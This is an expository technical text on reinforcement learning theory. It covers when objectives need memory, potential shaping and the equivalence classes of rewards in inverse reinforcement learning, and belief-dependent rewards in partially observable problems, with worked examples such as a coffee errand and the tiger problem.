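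Two objectives that need no memory can need some when an agent combines them. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses between work and play every day. Play gives 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5 per day. Work gives 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives:

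| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| play every day | 1.00 |
| work every day | 3.00 |
| play today, then work | 3.20 |
| play for two days, then work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers. If it plans afresh, it plays again and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proved that no choice of weights avoids this kind of problem in general. When objectives can have different discount rates and each has some influence, no memoryless combined preference can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, stay consistent over time and be indifferent whenever every objective is indifferent. The agent can fix this by remembering one number per objective, which starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by that objective's discount factor divided by the combined one. If the combined discount factor is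 0.9, the number for work stays at 1 and the number for play shrinks to 5/9 of its value each day. Play is then worth 0.5 today but only 0.28 tomorrow, less than the 0.3 for work, so the agent plays once and then works.

This fixes the inconsistency by holding the agent to the weights it had on the first day. Pitis thinks this is a bad way to plan for the long term, because preferences change and later generations should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences. Pitis suggests letting the old weights fade, which makes the agent somewhat less consistent.

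### Remembering the reward so far

Many people would prefer a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists usually model this preference by applying a curve f to the outcome and maximising the average of f. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), by Skalse and Abate, shows that when the outcome is a return G, there is generally no Markov reward on the original states whose return is f(G), unless f is a straight line.

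Suppose a player first wins 0 or 2 on the toss of a coin, then chooses between a sure 1 and a gamble that pays 3 or 0 with equal probability. The player wants a total of at least 3. After winning 2, the sure 1 guarantees success. After winning 0, the player needs the gamble, which succeeds half the time. A player who remembers the first result can therefore succeed with probability ¾, compared with ½ for one who does not, whatever that player chooses. If the memory state is the total so far, the objective becomes a Markov reward of 1 for the step that brings the total to at least 3.

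The same method works for any f if there is no discounting and the number of steps is limited. If c is the total before a step and c′ is the total after it, the designer sets the reward for that step to f(c′) − f(c). The rewards add up to f(final total) − f(starting total), and the expected value of this sum is the expected utility the designer wants, apart from a constant.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls this running total the stock and lets it start at any value. With f(x) = −|x|, a reward of 1 per apple and a starting stock of −3, the best policy is to collect exactly three apples. If the office in the errand wanted exactly three cups of coffee, the first three deliveries would each earn 1 and every later one would earn −1. The same policy can handle a different number of cups if the starting stock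 is changed. Ávila Pires and colleagues used this method to train a single agent to reach a range of chosen scores in the video game Pong.

With discounting, the stock has to keep past rewards in proportion to future ones, so the update is c′ = (c + r)/γ. For f(x) = −|x|, the right reward on the augmented state is γf(c′) − f(c). This has the form of potential shaping with f as the potential and no other reward, but it can still affect behaviour. Shaping with a potential Φ leaves behaviour unchanged only because γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero, whereas the stock can grow as fast as 1/γⁿ. The last term, γⁿf(cₙ), is minus the distance between the discounted return so far and the target, which is the whole objective.

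Ávila Pires and colleagues proved that a similar reward works whenever scaling the stock by γ scales f(c) − f(0) by a constant factor. If the process can go on forever, f must also have bounded slope. When these conditions fail, the stock alone is not enough, but the designer can add the time to the state. Let g be the discounted total so far and w = γᵗ the current discount. If f is continuous, a reward of (f(g′) − f(g))/w at each step gives a discounted sum of f(G) − f(0).

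### What no memory repairs

All of these objectives assign a number to each history and then take an average. Any reward on augmented states has this form, because the history determines the memory state. Suppose an agent tosses a coin before it starts and then follows one of two policies. Under any reward and any memory, its expected return is the average of the two policies' returns, so if the two policies are equally good, the mixture is just as good. Because of this averaging, every such objective has to satisfy independence.

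Wanting a predictable return breaks this rule. Suppose the objective is the mean return minus four times its variance. A sure return of 1 scores 1 and a sure return of 0 scores 0, so the first is preferred. Now mix each option, half and half, with a sure 0. The second option still scores 0, but the first becomes an even chance of 0 or 1, with mean ½ and variance ¼, so it scores −½. The preference has reversed, although the mixing only halved the probability that the choice affects the return.

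Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining that the coin has already landed unseen. If it landed one way, the choice makes no difference, and if it landed the other way, the sure 1 is better. Pitis is less convinced that preferences over histories must satisfy independence, because people often judge an outcome partly by what else might have happened. Anyone who cares about variance does this, since a single history has no variance.

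An objective that requires a mix of behaviours causes the same trouble. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. The value of this policy is the average of the values of always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors, so it can never be the only optimal policy. A soft-optimal agent that received the same reward for all three would play this mix, but because of its entropy bonus, not the reward. The designer could also treat many rounds as one history and reward equal counts, but the agent could then earn the reward by playing the three in a fixed rotation, which an opponent would soon notice.

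Memory also cannot make an objective Markov if it requires fairness between runs. Suppose each run is one day, in which an agent can deliver one cup to one of two offices, and the objective is to maximise the smaller of the two offices' expected numbers of cups. Always serving the same office scores 0, while tossing a coin each morning scores ½. Remembering how many cups each office has had that day doesn't help, because the smaller number is 0 every day, whatever the agent does. Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. Bowling and colleagues found that a limit on an expected quantity also violates independence, since mixing a plan that exceeds the limit with another plan can bring the expected quantity back within it.

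Memory also cannot make an objective Markov if the objective depends on what the agent could do, not just on what it did. Skalse and Abate discuss tasks such as always being *able* to return to the start. An agent could have the same history in two environments but be able to return in only one, and a reward based on that history would be the same in both.

### What the reward has to order

In one of Bowling and colleagues' examples, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. With a large enough penalty on variance, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They say that augmenting the state overcomes the problem. It does in the sense that a designer can then give a reward of 1 for choosing the opposite. This is easy once the policy depends only on the augmented state because, as Skalse and Abate point out, any deterministic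 policy over states is optimal under some reward. But augmentation does not give a reward that ranks all the other policies by mean and variance, because that ranking still violates independence. Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because learning algorithms in complex environments seldom find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the policies the algorithms do find.

Conditional value-at-risk, the average return over the worst share τ of outcomes, shows the difference clearly. Ávila Pires and colleagues use a result from 2011 to turn it into a search over policies and starting stocks c₀ for the largest value of

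−c₀ + (1/τ) E[min(c₀ + G, 0)]

For a fixed c₀, this is an ordinary expected utility, so a Markov reward on the state and the stock can represent it. But the best c₀ depends on the policy. With the right c₀, maximising the reward gives an optimal policy, although the reward does not rank every other policy by its conditional value-at-risk.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make this dependence part of what a reward means. They compare rewards to sentences in a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two rewards mean the same thing if they refer to the same preference ordering. They describe potential shaping as rewording that keeps the meaning, like turning an active sentence into a passive one.

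That holds for orderings over policies but not for orderings over short histories. In the errand, going from the kitchen to the hall and staying in the kitchen both earn 0 under the original reward. With a potential of 1 in the hall and 0 elsewhere, the first earns 0.9 and the second still earns 0. Someone who could ask the agent to choose between those two one-step histories could therefore tell the shaped reward from the original, even though both rewards lead to the same policy.

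## How the state space fixes which rewards count as equivalent

Potential shaping never changes an agent's policy, but other changes to the reward might also leave it unchanged, so shaping alone does not determine how large a reward equivalence class is. For soft-optimal policies, if rewards depend on the state and the action, the class has exactly one free number per state. Adding memory creates more states, so more rewards fit the same behaviour.

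### One free number per state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider rewards R(s, a) that depend only on the state and the action. Suppose an observer knows the dynamics, γ, β and the probability π(a | s) of every action in every state. Let V(s) be the smoothed maximum of the Q-values in state s, (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQᵦ(s, a)). This is also the return the agent can expect from s, including the entropy bonus. The formula for the soft-optimal policy then becomes log π(a | s) = β(Qᵦ(s, a) − V(s)). Replacing Qᵦ(s, a) with R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and rearranging gives

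R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The observer knows the first term but not V. Cao and colleagues proved that replacing V with any function v that assigns a number to each state gives a reward with π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its value function. To check this, suppose the next state is worth v(s′). Then Qᵦ(s, a) is (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s). Because the probabilities in a state add up to 1, the smoothed maximum of these Q-values is v(s), as supposed. The recursion for Q has only one solution, so these are the Q-values for that reward.

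The same result follows from counting. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, the values v(s). In the coffee errand, an observer who records only rooms has three states with two actions each, which gives six rewards and three free numbers. Adding the coffee bit makes four reachable states, so there are eight rewards and four free numbers.

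If two rewards in the same class come from the functions v₁ and v₂, they differ by shaping with the potential Φ = v₁ − v₂, averaged over next states, as subtracting their formulas shows. So for soft-optimal policies and rewards of the form R(s, a), shaping is the only ambiguity. Kang traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice models in 2002, and gives a version that also covers continuous states.

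### Three rewards for the same errand

A soft-optimal agent runs the coffee errand with β = 5 and γ = 0.9. The table shows how often it takes each action, followed by three rewards that each produce exactly this behaviour.

| Step | Probability | Original reward | Shaped reward | Reward with v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen, move to the hall | 78% | 0 | 0.9 | −0.05 |
| kitchen, stay | 22% | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
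| hall with coffee, to the office | 94% | 1 | 0 | −0.01 |
| hall with coffee, to the kitchen | 6% | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
| office, move to the hall | 72% | 0 | 0 | −0.07 |
| office, stay | 28% | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| hall without coffee, to the kitchen | 90% | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| hall without coffee, to the office | 10% | 0 | 0 | −0.46 |

The shaped reward comes from a potential of 1 on "hall with coffee" and 0 everywhere else. Moving from the kitchen to that state earns γ × 1 = 0.9. Both ways out of that state lose 1, so delivering the coffee earns 1 − 1 = 0 and carrying it back to the kitchen earns −1. The agent now gets its reward one step before the delivery, when 0.9 is worth as much as 1 a step later. If it carries the coffee back instead, the discounted −1 cancels the earlier 0.9. An observer who records only rooms cannot use this potential, because it gives the hall a value of 1 with coffee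 and 0 without.

Someone who read the shaped reward as a description of what the agent wants might conclude that it likes taking coffee out of the kitchen and does not care about deliveries. An observer can arrive at this reward through a standard procedure. Economists often fix the potential by choosing an anchor action in each state and treating its reward as known, usually zero. Kang explains that in a well-known model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and its cost is part of the model. In the errand, if the anchors are staying put in the end rooms and going to the kitchen from the hall, the observer recovers the original reward. If the hall's anchor is instead going to the office, with or without coffee, the observer gets the shaped reward. Kang calls anchoring a normalisation, not a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent.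 But every state needs its own anchor, so an observer who adds memory has to choose more anchors and cannot tell from behaviour whether those choices are right.

Another option is to choose one reward from the class by a mathematical criterion. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by least squares and bounds the error in estimating the chosen reward from limited data. That reward need not be the one the agent was pursuing.

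The last column uses v = 0, which makes each reward equal to (1/β) log π(a | s), a measure of how often the agent takes that action in that state. An agent with this reward has no reason to plan ahead, because every state is worth zero. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods for inferring rewards implicitly assume such a short-sighted agent, because they treat an action's probability as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward.

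### How memory enlarges the class

The formula also shows what happens to a class when an observer adds memory. Assume that the base dynamics are Markov, and that the memory updates deterministically without affecting them, as in the product construction. Assume also that the observer considers every reward on pairs of a reachable augmented state and an action.

If a reward depends only on the base state and the action, each augmented state has the same Q-values as the base state it contains. These values satisfy the recursion on the augmented states because the memory affects neither the reward nor the probabilities of the next base state, and the recursion has only one solution. The soft-optimal policy therefore ignores the memory. Two rewards of this kind have the same policy on the augmented states exactly when they have the same policy on the base states, so adding memory does not change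 which of them are equivalent.

What memory adds is rewards that depend on the past. Take a reward R(s, a) and shape it with a potential Φ(s, m) that depends on the memory. The result always depends on the memory too. To see this, let D be the largest difference between Φ(s, m₁) and Φ(s, m₂) for any base state s and memory states m₁ and m₂. If the shaped reward ignored the memory, then for every action

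Φ(s, m₁) − Φ(s, m₂) = γE[Φ(s′, m₁′) − Φ(s′, m₂′)]

The right-hand side is at most γD, so D would be at most γD. Since γ is below 1, D would have to be zero, so Φ would not depend on the memory after all.

For example, an agent whose reward is zero everywhere chooses evenly in every room because of the entropy bonus. Once the observer adds the coffee bit, this behaviour also fits an agent that receives 0.9 for leaving the kitchen and -1 for leaving the hall with coffee, in either direction. This second agent makes the same choices with or without coffee, even though its reward depends on whether it has coffee.

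The class contains a reward that does not depend on the memory exactly when the soft-optimal policy ignores the memory. If the policy ignores it, setting v = 0 gives the reward (1/β) log π(a | s), which depends only on the base state and the action. Conversely, if some reward in the class depends only on these, the argument with the copied Q-values shows that its policy ignores the memory, and every other reward in the class has the same policy.

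The errand fails this test, because the agent in the hall goes to the office 94% of the time with coffee and 10% of the time without. Shaping can change where the reward depends on coffee, but it can't remove the dependence. Let c be the potential of the hall with coffee minus that of the hall without. After shaping, having coffee changes the reward for going to the office by 1 − c and the reward for going to the kitchen by −c, and no value of c makes both changes zero. In the original reward c is 0, so coffee affects only the reward for going to the office. In the shaped reward c is 1, so coffee affects only the reward for going to the kitchen.

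An observer could also use the augmented states but assume that the reward ignores the memory. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning True Objectives* that restricting the rewards in advance leaves exactly the members of the equivalence class that meet the restriction. Under this assumption, the observer recovers the equivalence class for the base states if the policy ignores the memory, and finds no compatible reward if the policy depends on it.

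The assumption that memory does not affect the dynamics is necessary. When actions are delayed, an agent whose reward depends only on rooms still has to account for the queue of pending actions, so its policy depends on the memory even though its reward does not.

Some designers have used potentials on memory without describing them that way. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended shaping to potentials Φ(s, a) that give a number to each action in a state, so that a designer can recommend particular actions. One of their rules adds

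Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)/γ

to the reward at step t. This is not Markov on the base state, because it depends on the previous step. But if the memory records the previous state and action, it is ordinary shaping with the potential Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)/γ. With γ = 0.9, a designer who recommends going from the hall to the office might add 1 when the agent does so and take back 1.11 at the next step. Skalse and colleagues expect further transformations of this kind to leave optimal policies unchanged once rewards no longer have to be Markov.

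### Rewards that depend on where a step leads

If the reward can also depend on the next state, the class of equivalent rewards is larger. Skalse and colleagues proved that a soft-optimal policy then determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, their term for any change that leaves the average reward of each action in each state the same.

Suppose that when the agent heads for the office with coffee, it takes a wrong turn one time in five and ends up back in the kitchen. If arriving at the office earns 1 and arriving in the kitchen earns 0, heading for the office earns 0.8 on average. The average is also 0.8 if arriving at the office earns 0 and the wrong turn earns 4. The agent behaves the same in both cases, even though in the second it is rewarded only for the wrong turn. In the original errand, each action has only one possible outcome, so redistribution can only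 change the rewards for steps that never happen.

Redistribution disappears if the observer assumes that rewards have the form R(s, a). Skalse and colleagues say that a designer's choice between this form and R(s, a, s′) is usually a formality. The designer can remove a reward's dependence on the next state by adding auxiliary states that record what just happened. But an observer may have no data on such states. Using R(s, a) then amounts to assuming that the agent does not care where a step leads, which may be false.

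Even if the observer can see the auxiliary states, the ambiguity may remain in another form. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the agent enters one state just after making a delivery and another just after taking the wrong turn. Subtracting 1 from the reward in the first state and adding 4 to the reward in the second is potential shaping, with a potential of 1 on the first state and −4 on the second. Whenever the agent heads for the office with coffee, the average potential of the next state is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the rewards of earlier steps do not change.

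Without wrong turns, assuming that the reward depends only on the state can remove nearly all the ambiguity. Kang gives the exact condition for this. The behaviour determines such a reward up to a constant if and only if the only potentials that keep it a function of the state alone are constant ones. In other words, no other potential has the same expected next value for every action in a state. For this kind of reward, the errand takes its five-state form, with "just delivered" as a separate state. Any suitable potential must satisfy the following equalities:

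- From the kitchen, the agent can stay or go to the hall with coffee, so these two states have the same potential.
- From the hall with coffee, it can go to the kitchen or make a delivery, so "just delivered" has that potential too.
- From the hall without coffee, it can go to the kitchen or to the office without delivering anything, so the office has that potential as well.
- From the office, it can stay or go to the hall without coffee, so the last state also has that potential.

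The potential is therefore constant, so an observer who knows that the reward depends only on these five states can recover the reward up to a constant.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2017, is designed to use such restrictions. It trains one function to represent the reward and another to represent the potential. The aim is for only the first to contain what the agent wants. Kang shows that this works if the reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the possible transitions connect the states well enough, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity can return.

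### Optimal agents and comparisons of whole runs

An agent that always takes a best action reveals less than a soft-optimal one. Skalse and colleagues assume that the observer knows every optimal action in each state, for instance because the agent takes each of them with some probability. A reward R₂ then fits the behaviour if and only if there is a function Ψ such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

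for every state and action, with equality for the optimal actions and no others. Ψ is the optimal value function for R₂, and the inequality means that every other action does worse.

The errand with the coffee bit has one best action in each of its four states. The observer can choose any four values for Ψ and any four positive amounts by which the other actions fall short. That makes eight free numbers for eight rewards, so the behaviour puts only inequalities on the rewards and does not fix any combination of them exactly. For example, a reward of 0 for each best action and −1 for each of the others fits an optimal agent, but not the soft-optimal agent in the table, which avoids some inferior actions much more than others.

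The result about when a class needs no memory also holds for optimal agents, with sets of optimal actions in place of probabilities. A reward that depends only on the base state and the action can produce these sets only if they are the same for every memory state. When they are, a reward of 0 for optimal actions and −1 for all others produces them.

An observer might also ask people to compare whole trajectories. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who chooses trajectory 1 over trajectory 2 with probability exp(βG₁)/(exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the returns. With unlimited comparisons of infinite trajectories, the observer can learn the reward of every reachable step up to potential shaping, but the potential must be the same in all possible starting states. A potential that differed between starting states would change some returns relative to others. The observer can infer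 how large a difference in return is from how often the person chooses the trajectory with the lower return. Without these errors, the observer could not learn the scale of the reward.

Suppose the errand can start in any of the three rooms. If the state is only the room, the potential must be the same everywhere, which leaves one free number. Adding the coffee bit to the state gives two free numbers, because the agent never starts in the hall with coffee and the potential there can take any value. The shaped reward in the table uses the second free number. It gives every complete run the same return as the original reward, so neither comparing complete runs nor watching the agent can distinguish the two rewards.

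### Agents that know when they will stop

So far we have assumed that the agent acts forever. An agent that will stop after a fixed number of steps behaves differently as the end approaches, and this can reveal the potential. Suppose the agent in the table is in the kitchen and has one decision left. Under the original reward, staying and leaving both earn 0, so it is equally likely to do either. Under the shaped reward, leaving earns 0.9, and no later step cancels that gain. With β = 5, the agent is then about 90 times as likely to leave as to stay.

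Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this is enough to recover the whole reward. They assume deterministic dynamics, a single starting state, a soft-optimal agent, and a reward R(s, a) that does not change over time. They draw a graph with a node for each state-action pair and an arrow from one pair to another if the second can follow the first. When every node can be reached from every other by following arrows, the behaviour determines the reward up to a constant, given enough steps, if and only if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle.

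A single state in which the agent can stay put is enough to meet this condition, because it creates a cycle of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze should let the mouse stay still. In the errand, the agent can stay in the kitchen, so its reward is identifiable with or without the coffee bit. The theorem guarantees this if the number of steps is at least twice the time after which the agent could be in any state and taking any action. For an agent that starts in the kitchen, this time is three steps without the coffee bit and four with it, so six steps are enough in the first case and eight in the second.

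Other kinds of memory can make the reward unidentifiable again. Suppose the observer adds a bit that records whether the number of steps so far is even. Every cycle in the graph then has an even length, and the condition fails. The reward might include an extra 1 on every even-numbered step. All runs of the same length would receive the same extra amount, so the extra reward would not affect the agent's choices, and the observer could not detect it.

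Cao and colleagues show that if the reward can depend on the exact time, the whole ambiguity returns, with one free number for every state at every time step. Kim and colleagues' result therefore depends on the agent taking the time into account when it chooses, while the observer assumes that the reward does not depend on time.

Shehab and colleagues extended the analysis to random dynamics and showed that each equivalence class consists of one reward plus a linear space of possible changes. The observer can compute this space from the dynamics. If it has only one dimension, the behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. The computation needed to test this grows polynomially with the size of the problem, although adding memory can make the problem much larger. They tried the test on a five-by-five grid with a horizon of 15 steps, where each move succeeded 90% of the time and otherwise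 led to a random neighbouring cell or left the agent where it was. The reward was identifiable up to a constant in this setting, but it was no longer identifiable to that degree when the agent had to change cells at every step.

### When every history is a state

If the memory is the whole history, behaviour can reveal little about the rewards. An agent that starts the errand in a known room and makes ten decisions can face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 histories before a decision. Two actions are possible after each history, so there are 2,046 rewards. Even if the observer knew the probability of every action after every history, 1,023 numbers would remain free.

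Running totals and beliefs about hidden facts can take continuous values, which makes the states too many to count. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theory to very general state and action spaces, for agents with a fixed number of steps and time-varying rewards. They proved that two rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping, apart from differences on steps that have probability zero. The potential can be any bounded function of the state at each time, so an observer who includes a running total in the state has to allow for potentials that depend on that total.

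They also show that a large class of policies has a reward that explains it. For finite sets of actions, let h be the history and π(a | h) the probability of an action after it. The reward is the one with v = 0 again:

R(h, a) = (1/β) log π(a | h)

No rewards follow the last decision, so the agent's Q-values there are just these rewards, and their smoothed maximum is zero. The future is therefore also worth zero at the decision before that, and the same argument applies to every earlier decision. So the agent always chooses each action with probability exactly π(a | h). If the process goes on forever, the same reward works as long as the probabilities stay above some positive minimum.

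For example, an agent might turn towards the office with probability 0.9 when the number of steps so far is prime and 0.1 when it is not, whether or not it has coffee. If states are histories, there is a reward for which this behaviour is soft-optimal. No reward on the rooms alone, or on the rooms and the coffee bit, can explain it, because the agent would then choose with the same probabilities whenever it was in the same state.

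For an agent that goes on forever, soft-optimality requires only that assumption and that every action have positive probability. Cao and colleagues' theorem shows that any policy meeting these two conditions is soft-optimal for some reward, whatever states the observer has chosen. If the states are rooms, the observer can tell that the model is wrong when the agent turns one way in a room with coffee and the other way in the same room without it. If the states are whole histories, the only behaviour that can count against the model is never taking some action.

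## Belief states and rewards that depend on beliefs

As in the cookie example, an agent that cannot see the whole state may need memory even if its reward is Markov. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra used the tiger problem to explain this in 1998. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door. The discount factor is 0.95.

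The hidden state is which door the tiger is behind. An agent that could see it would need no memory, because it could always open the other door. If the agent can only listen, it has to take into account everything it has heard since it last opened a door.

### The belief update

Problems like this are partially observable Markov decision processes. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, define them by adding a set of observations, an observation rule and a starting belief to an ordinary decision process. The observation rule O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. Many methods replace the history of actions and observations with a belief state b, which gives the probability b(s) of each hidden state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

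b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ τ(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each hidden state after the action. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and dividing by P(o | b, a), the total probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction is the old belief. If the agent starts at 0.5 for each side and hears the tiger on the left, the numerators are 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for left and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for right. They add up to 0.5, so the new belief for left is 0.425/0.5 = 0.85. If the agent hears the tiger on the left again, this belief rises to 0.7225/0.745, or about 0.97. If it hears the tiger on the right instead, the belief returns to 0.5. The belief depends only on how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other.

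### Why the belief is enough memory

Suppose the reward depends on the hidden state and the action. The agent's expected reward for an action is then

R(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

which depends only on the belief and the action. They also determine the probability of each observation, and the observation then determines the next belief. So beliefs are the states of a decision process with Markov dynamics and a Markov reward, an idea that goes back to Åström's work on control in 1965. As Toro Icarte and colleagues note, any optimal policy for this process is also optimal for the original problem. The belief is a memory state, and Bayes' rule is its update rule.

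This memory can take infinitely many values. In the tiger problem, each difference between the number of noises heard on the left and on the right gives a different belief, and that difference can be any integer. An optimal agent uses only five of these beliefs. It listens until it has heard two more noises from one side than from the other and then opens the opposite door, so its belief that the tiger is on the left is always 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 or 0.97. Starting from an even belief, this policy has a value of about 19.4.

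A belief about the current hidden state is not enough if the reward also depends on earlier hidden states. *Enabling Markovian Representations under Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli, León and Malvone, 2022) shows that adding the previous state to both the state and the observation can fail to fix this. In its example, an agent starts in s₁ with probability 0.3 or in s₂ with probability 0.7, and the two look the same. It then moves to s₃ and chooses whether to go to s₁ or s₂, earning 1 if it does not return to where it started. Its best choice is s₁, which succeeds 70% of the time. With the previous state added, the agent can see where it started and always succeed, so the augmented problem has an optimal policy that the real agent cannot follow.

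To prevent this, Belardinelli and colleagues require the rewards to match along sequences of beliefs as well as sequences of states. However, they compute the reward for a belief sequence by multiplying the separate probabilities for each step, which is correct only if the hidden states at different times are independent. The tiger stays where it is while the agent listens, so an agent rewarded with 1 when the tiger has not moved should always receive 1, but their formula gives 0.5 for the first listen. It is safer to add the memory to the hidden state, leave the observations unchanged, and have the agent update a joint belief about the hidden state and the memory. In the three-state example, the agent then arrives in s₃ assigning probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 to its two possible starting states.

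### Rewards that depend on the belief

R(b, a) is linear in the belief because it is an average over hidden states. If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100. This crosses zero at p ≈ 0.91, so a belief of 0.85 is not enough to make opening the door worthwhile.

Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, drop this restriction and let the reward be a function of the belief itself. They had in mind tasks such as surveillance, where the aim is to gain information. An agent looking for a hidden object can succeed without seeing it, by checking every place but one. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot capture this success, because it depends on what the agent has ruled out.

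Araya-López and colleagues' main example is negative entropy. The entropy of a belief in bits is H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s). In the tiger problem it is 1 for an even belief, about 0.61 at 0.85, about 0.20 at 0.97, and 0 at certainty, so a reward that falls with entropy is highest when the agent is certain. Negative entropy is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, so replacing a belief with a mix of more extreme beliefs that average to it raises the average reward. Araya-López and colleagues proved that if the reward is convex, the agent's value function is convex too. Existing planning algorithms already rely on this property for ordinary rewards, so they need only small changes once a set of tangents is used to approximate the reward curve. The approximation error shrinks as the tangents get closer together, even though the slope of the entropy is infinite where the agent becomes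 certain.

Some of these rewards can be replaced by rewards that do not depend on beliefs. For example, the larger of p and 1 − p is exactly the reward an agent would expect if it also had to guess the tiger's side at each step, earned 1 for a correct guess, and was not told whether it was right. The same method works for any reward that is the maximum of finitely many straight lines, with one possible guess for each line. Medical diagnosis fits this pattern because a designer can reward the doctor's final best guess.

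Araya-López and colleagues mention the objection that information is always a means to something else, so a well-defined problem should never reward it directly. They reply that designers sometimes want to separate the search for information from its use. A reward for information itself can be equivalent to a reward for what the information is used for, which is a problem for someone inferring a reward from behaviour.

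### Potentials on beliefs

Potential shaping works on beliefs as it does on other memory states. The designer chooses a number Φ(b) for each belief and adds γΦ(b′) − Φ(b) to the reward. The shape of Φ determines whether the result can still be written as a reward on hidden states.

Suppose first that Φ is linear, so that Φ(b) = Σₛ b(s)φ(s) for some potential φ on the hidden states. The average of the next belief, over everything the agent might observe, is simply the prediction it made before observing. The expected shaping term for action a is therefore

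γE[Φ(b′)] − Φ(b) = Σₛ b(s) (γE[φ(s′) | s, a] − φ(s))

This is ordinary shaping on hidden states, averaged over the belief. However, an agent that sees its rewards can learn about the hidden state from them. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, the history should include the rewards. For example, if φ is 1 when the tiger is on the left and 0 when it is on the right, a listen earns −1.05 in the first case and −1 in the second, so the agent would know where the tiger was after one listen. Shaping on hidden states is therefore safe only if the agent cannot see these rewards as they arrive, or receives their average over its belief.

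If Φ is not linear, the shaped reward cannot be linear either. Suppose that for some action the expected shaping term were Σₛ b(s)g(s). Because γ is below 1, some potential φ on hidden states satisfies γE[φ(s′) | s, a] − φ(s) = g(s). Φ(b) and the average of φ over b then satisfy the same equation, so their difference at any belief is γ times its average at the next beliefs. Since γ is below 1, the difference must be zero everywhere, so Φ must be linear.

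When the observer knows a soft-optimal agent's policy at every belief, the size of the equivalence classes depends on whether the reward is a function of the hidden state or of the belief. If the reward can depend only on the hidden state and the action, two rewards are equivalent exactly when they differ by a potential on hidden states. The tiger problem has two hidden states and three actions, so its reward function has six values, and each equivalence class has two free parameters, the same as if the agent could see the tiger. If the reward can be any function of the belief and the action, each class has one free parameter for every belief, and the tiger problem has infinitely many beliefs.

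### An equivalent reward for information

Let the potential be negative entropy, Φ(b) = −H(b). The first listen reduces the entropy of the agent's belief from 1 to 0.61, so it earns an added −0.95 × 0.61 + 1 ≈ 0.42. (Araya-López and colleagues add log₂|S| to the negative entropy so that it is zero for an even belief. This constant lowers every reward by the same amount, so the first listen earns an added 0.37.) The table shows the expected rewards for Φ and 10Φ.

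| Belief about the likelier side | Action | Original reward | With negative entropy | With ten times negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | listen | −1.00 | −0.58 | 3.21 |
| 0.85 | listen | −1.00 | −0.77 | 1.29 |
| 0.97 | open the other door | 6.68 | 5.92 | −0.87 |
| 0.50 | open a door | −45.00 | −44.95 | −44.50 |

All three rewards lead to the same behaviour. With the single potential, an agent that hears the tiger twice on the same side earns an extra 0.42 for each listen. It then loses 0.75 when it opens the door, because the tiger moves and the agent is uncertain again. The discounted total is 0.42 + 0.95 × 0.42 − 0.9025 × 0.75 ≈ 0.14. An agent that opened three doors in a row without listening would get the same 0.14 from shaping.

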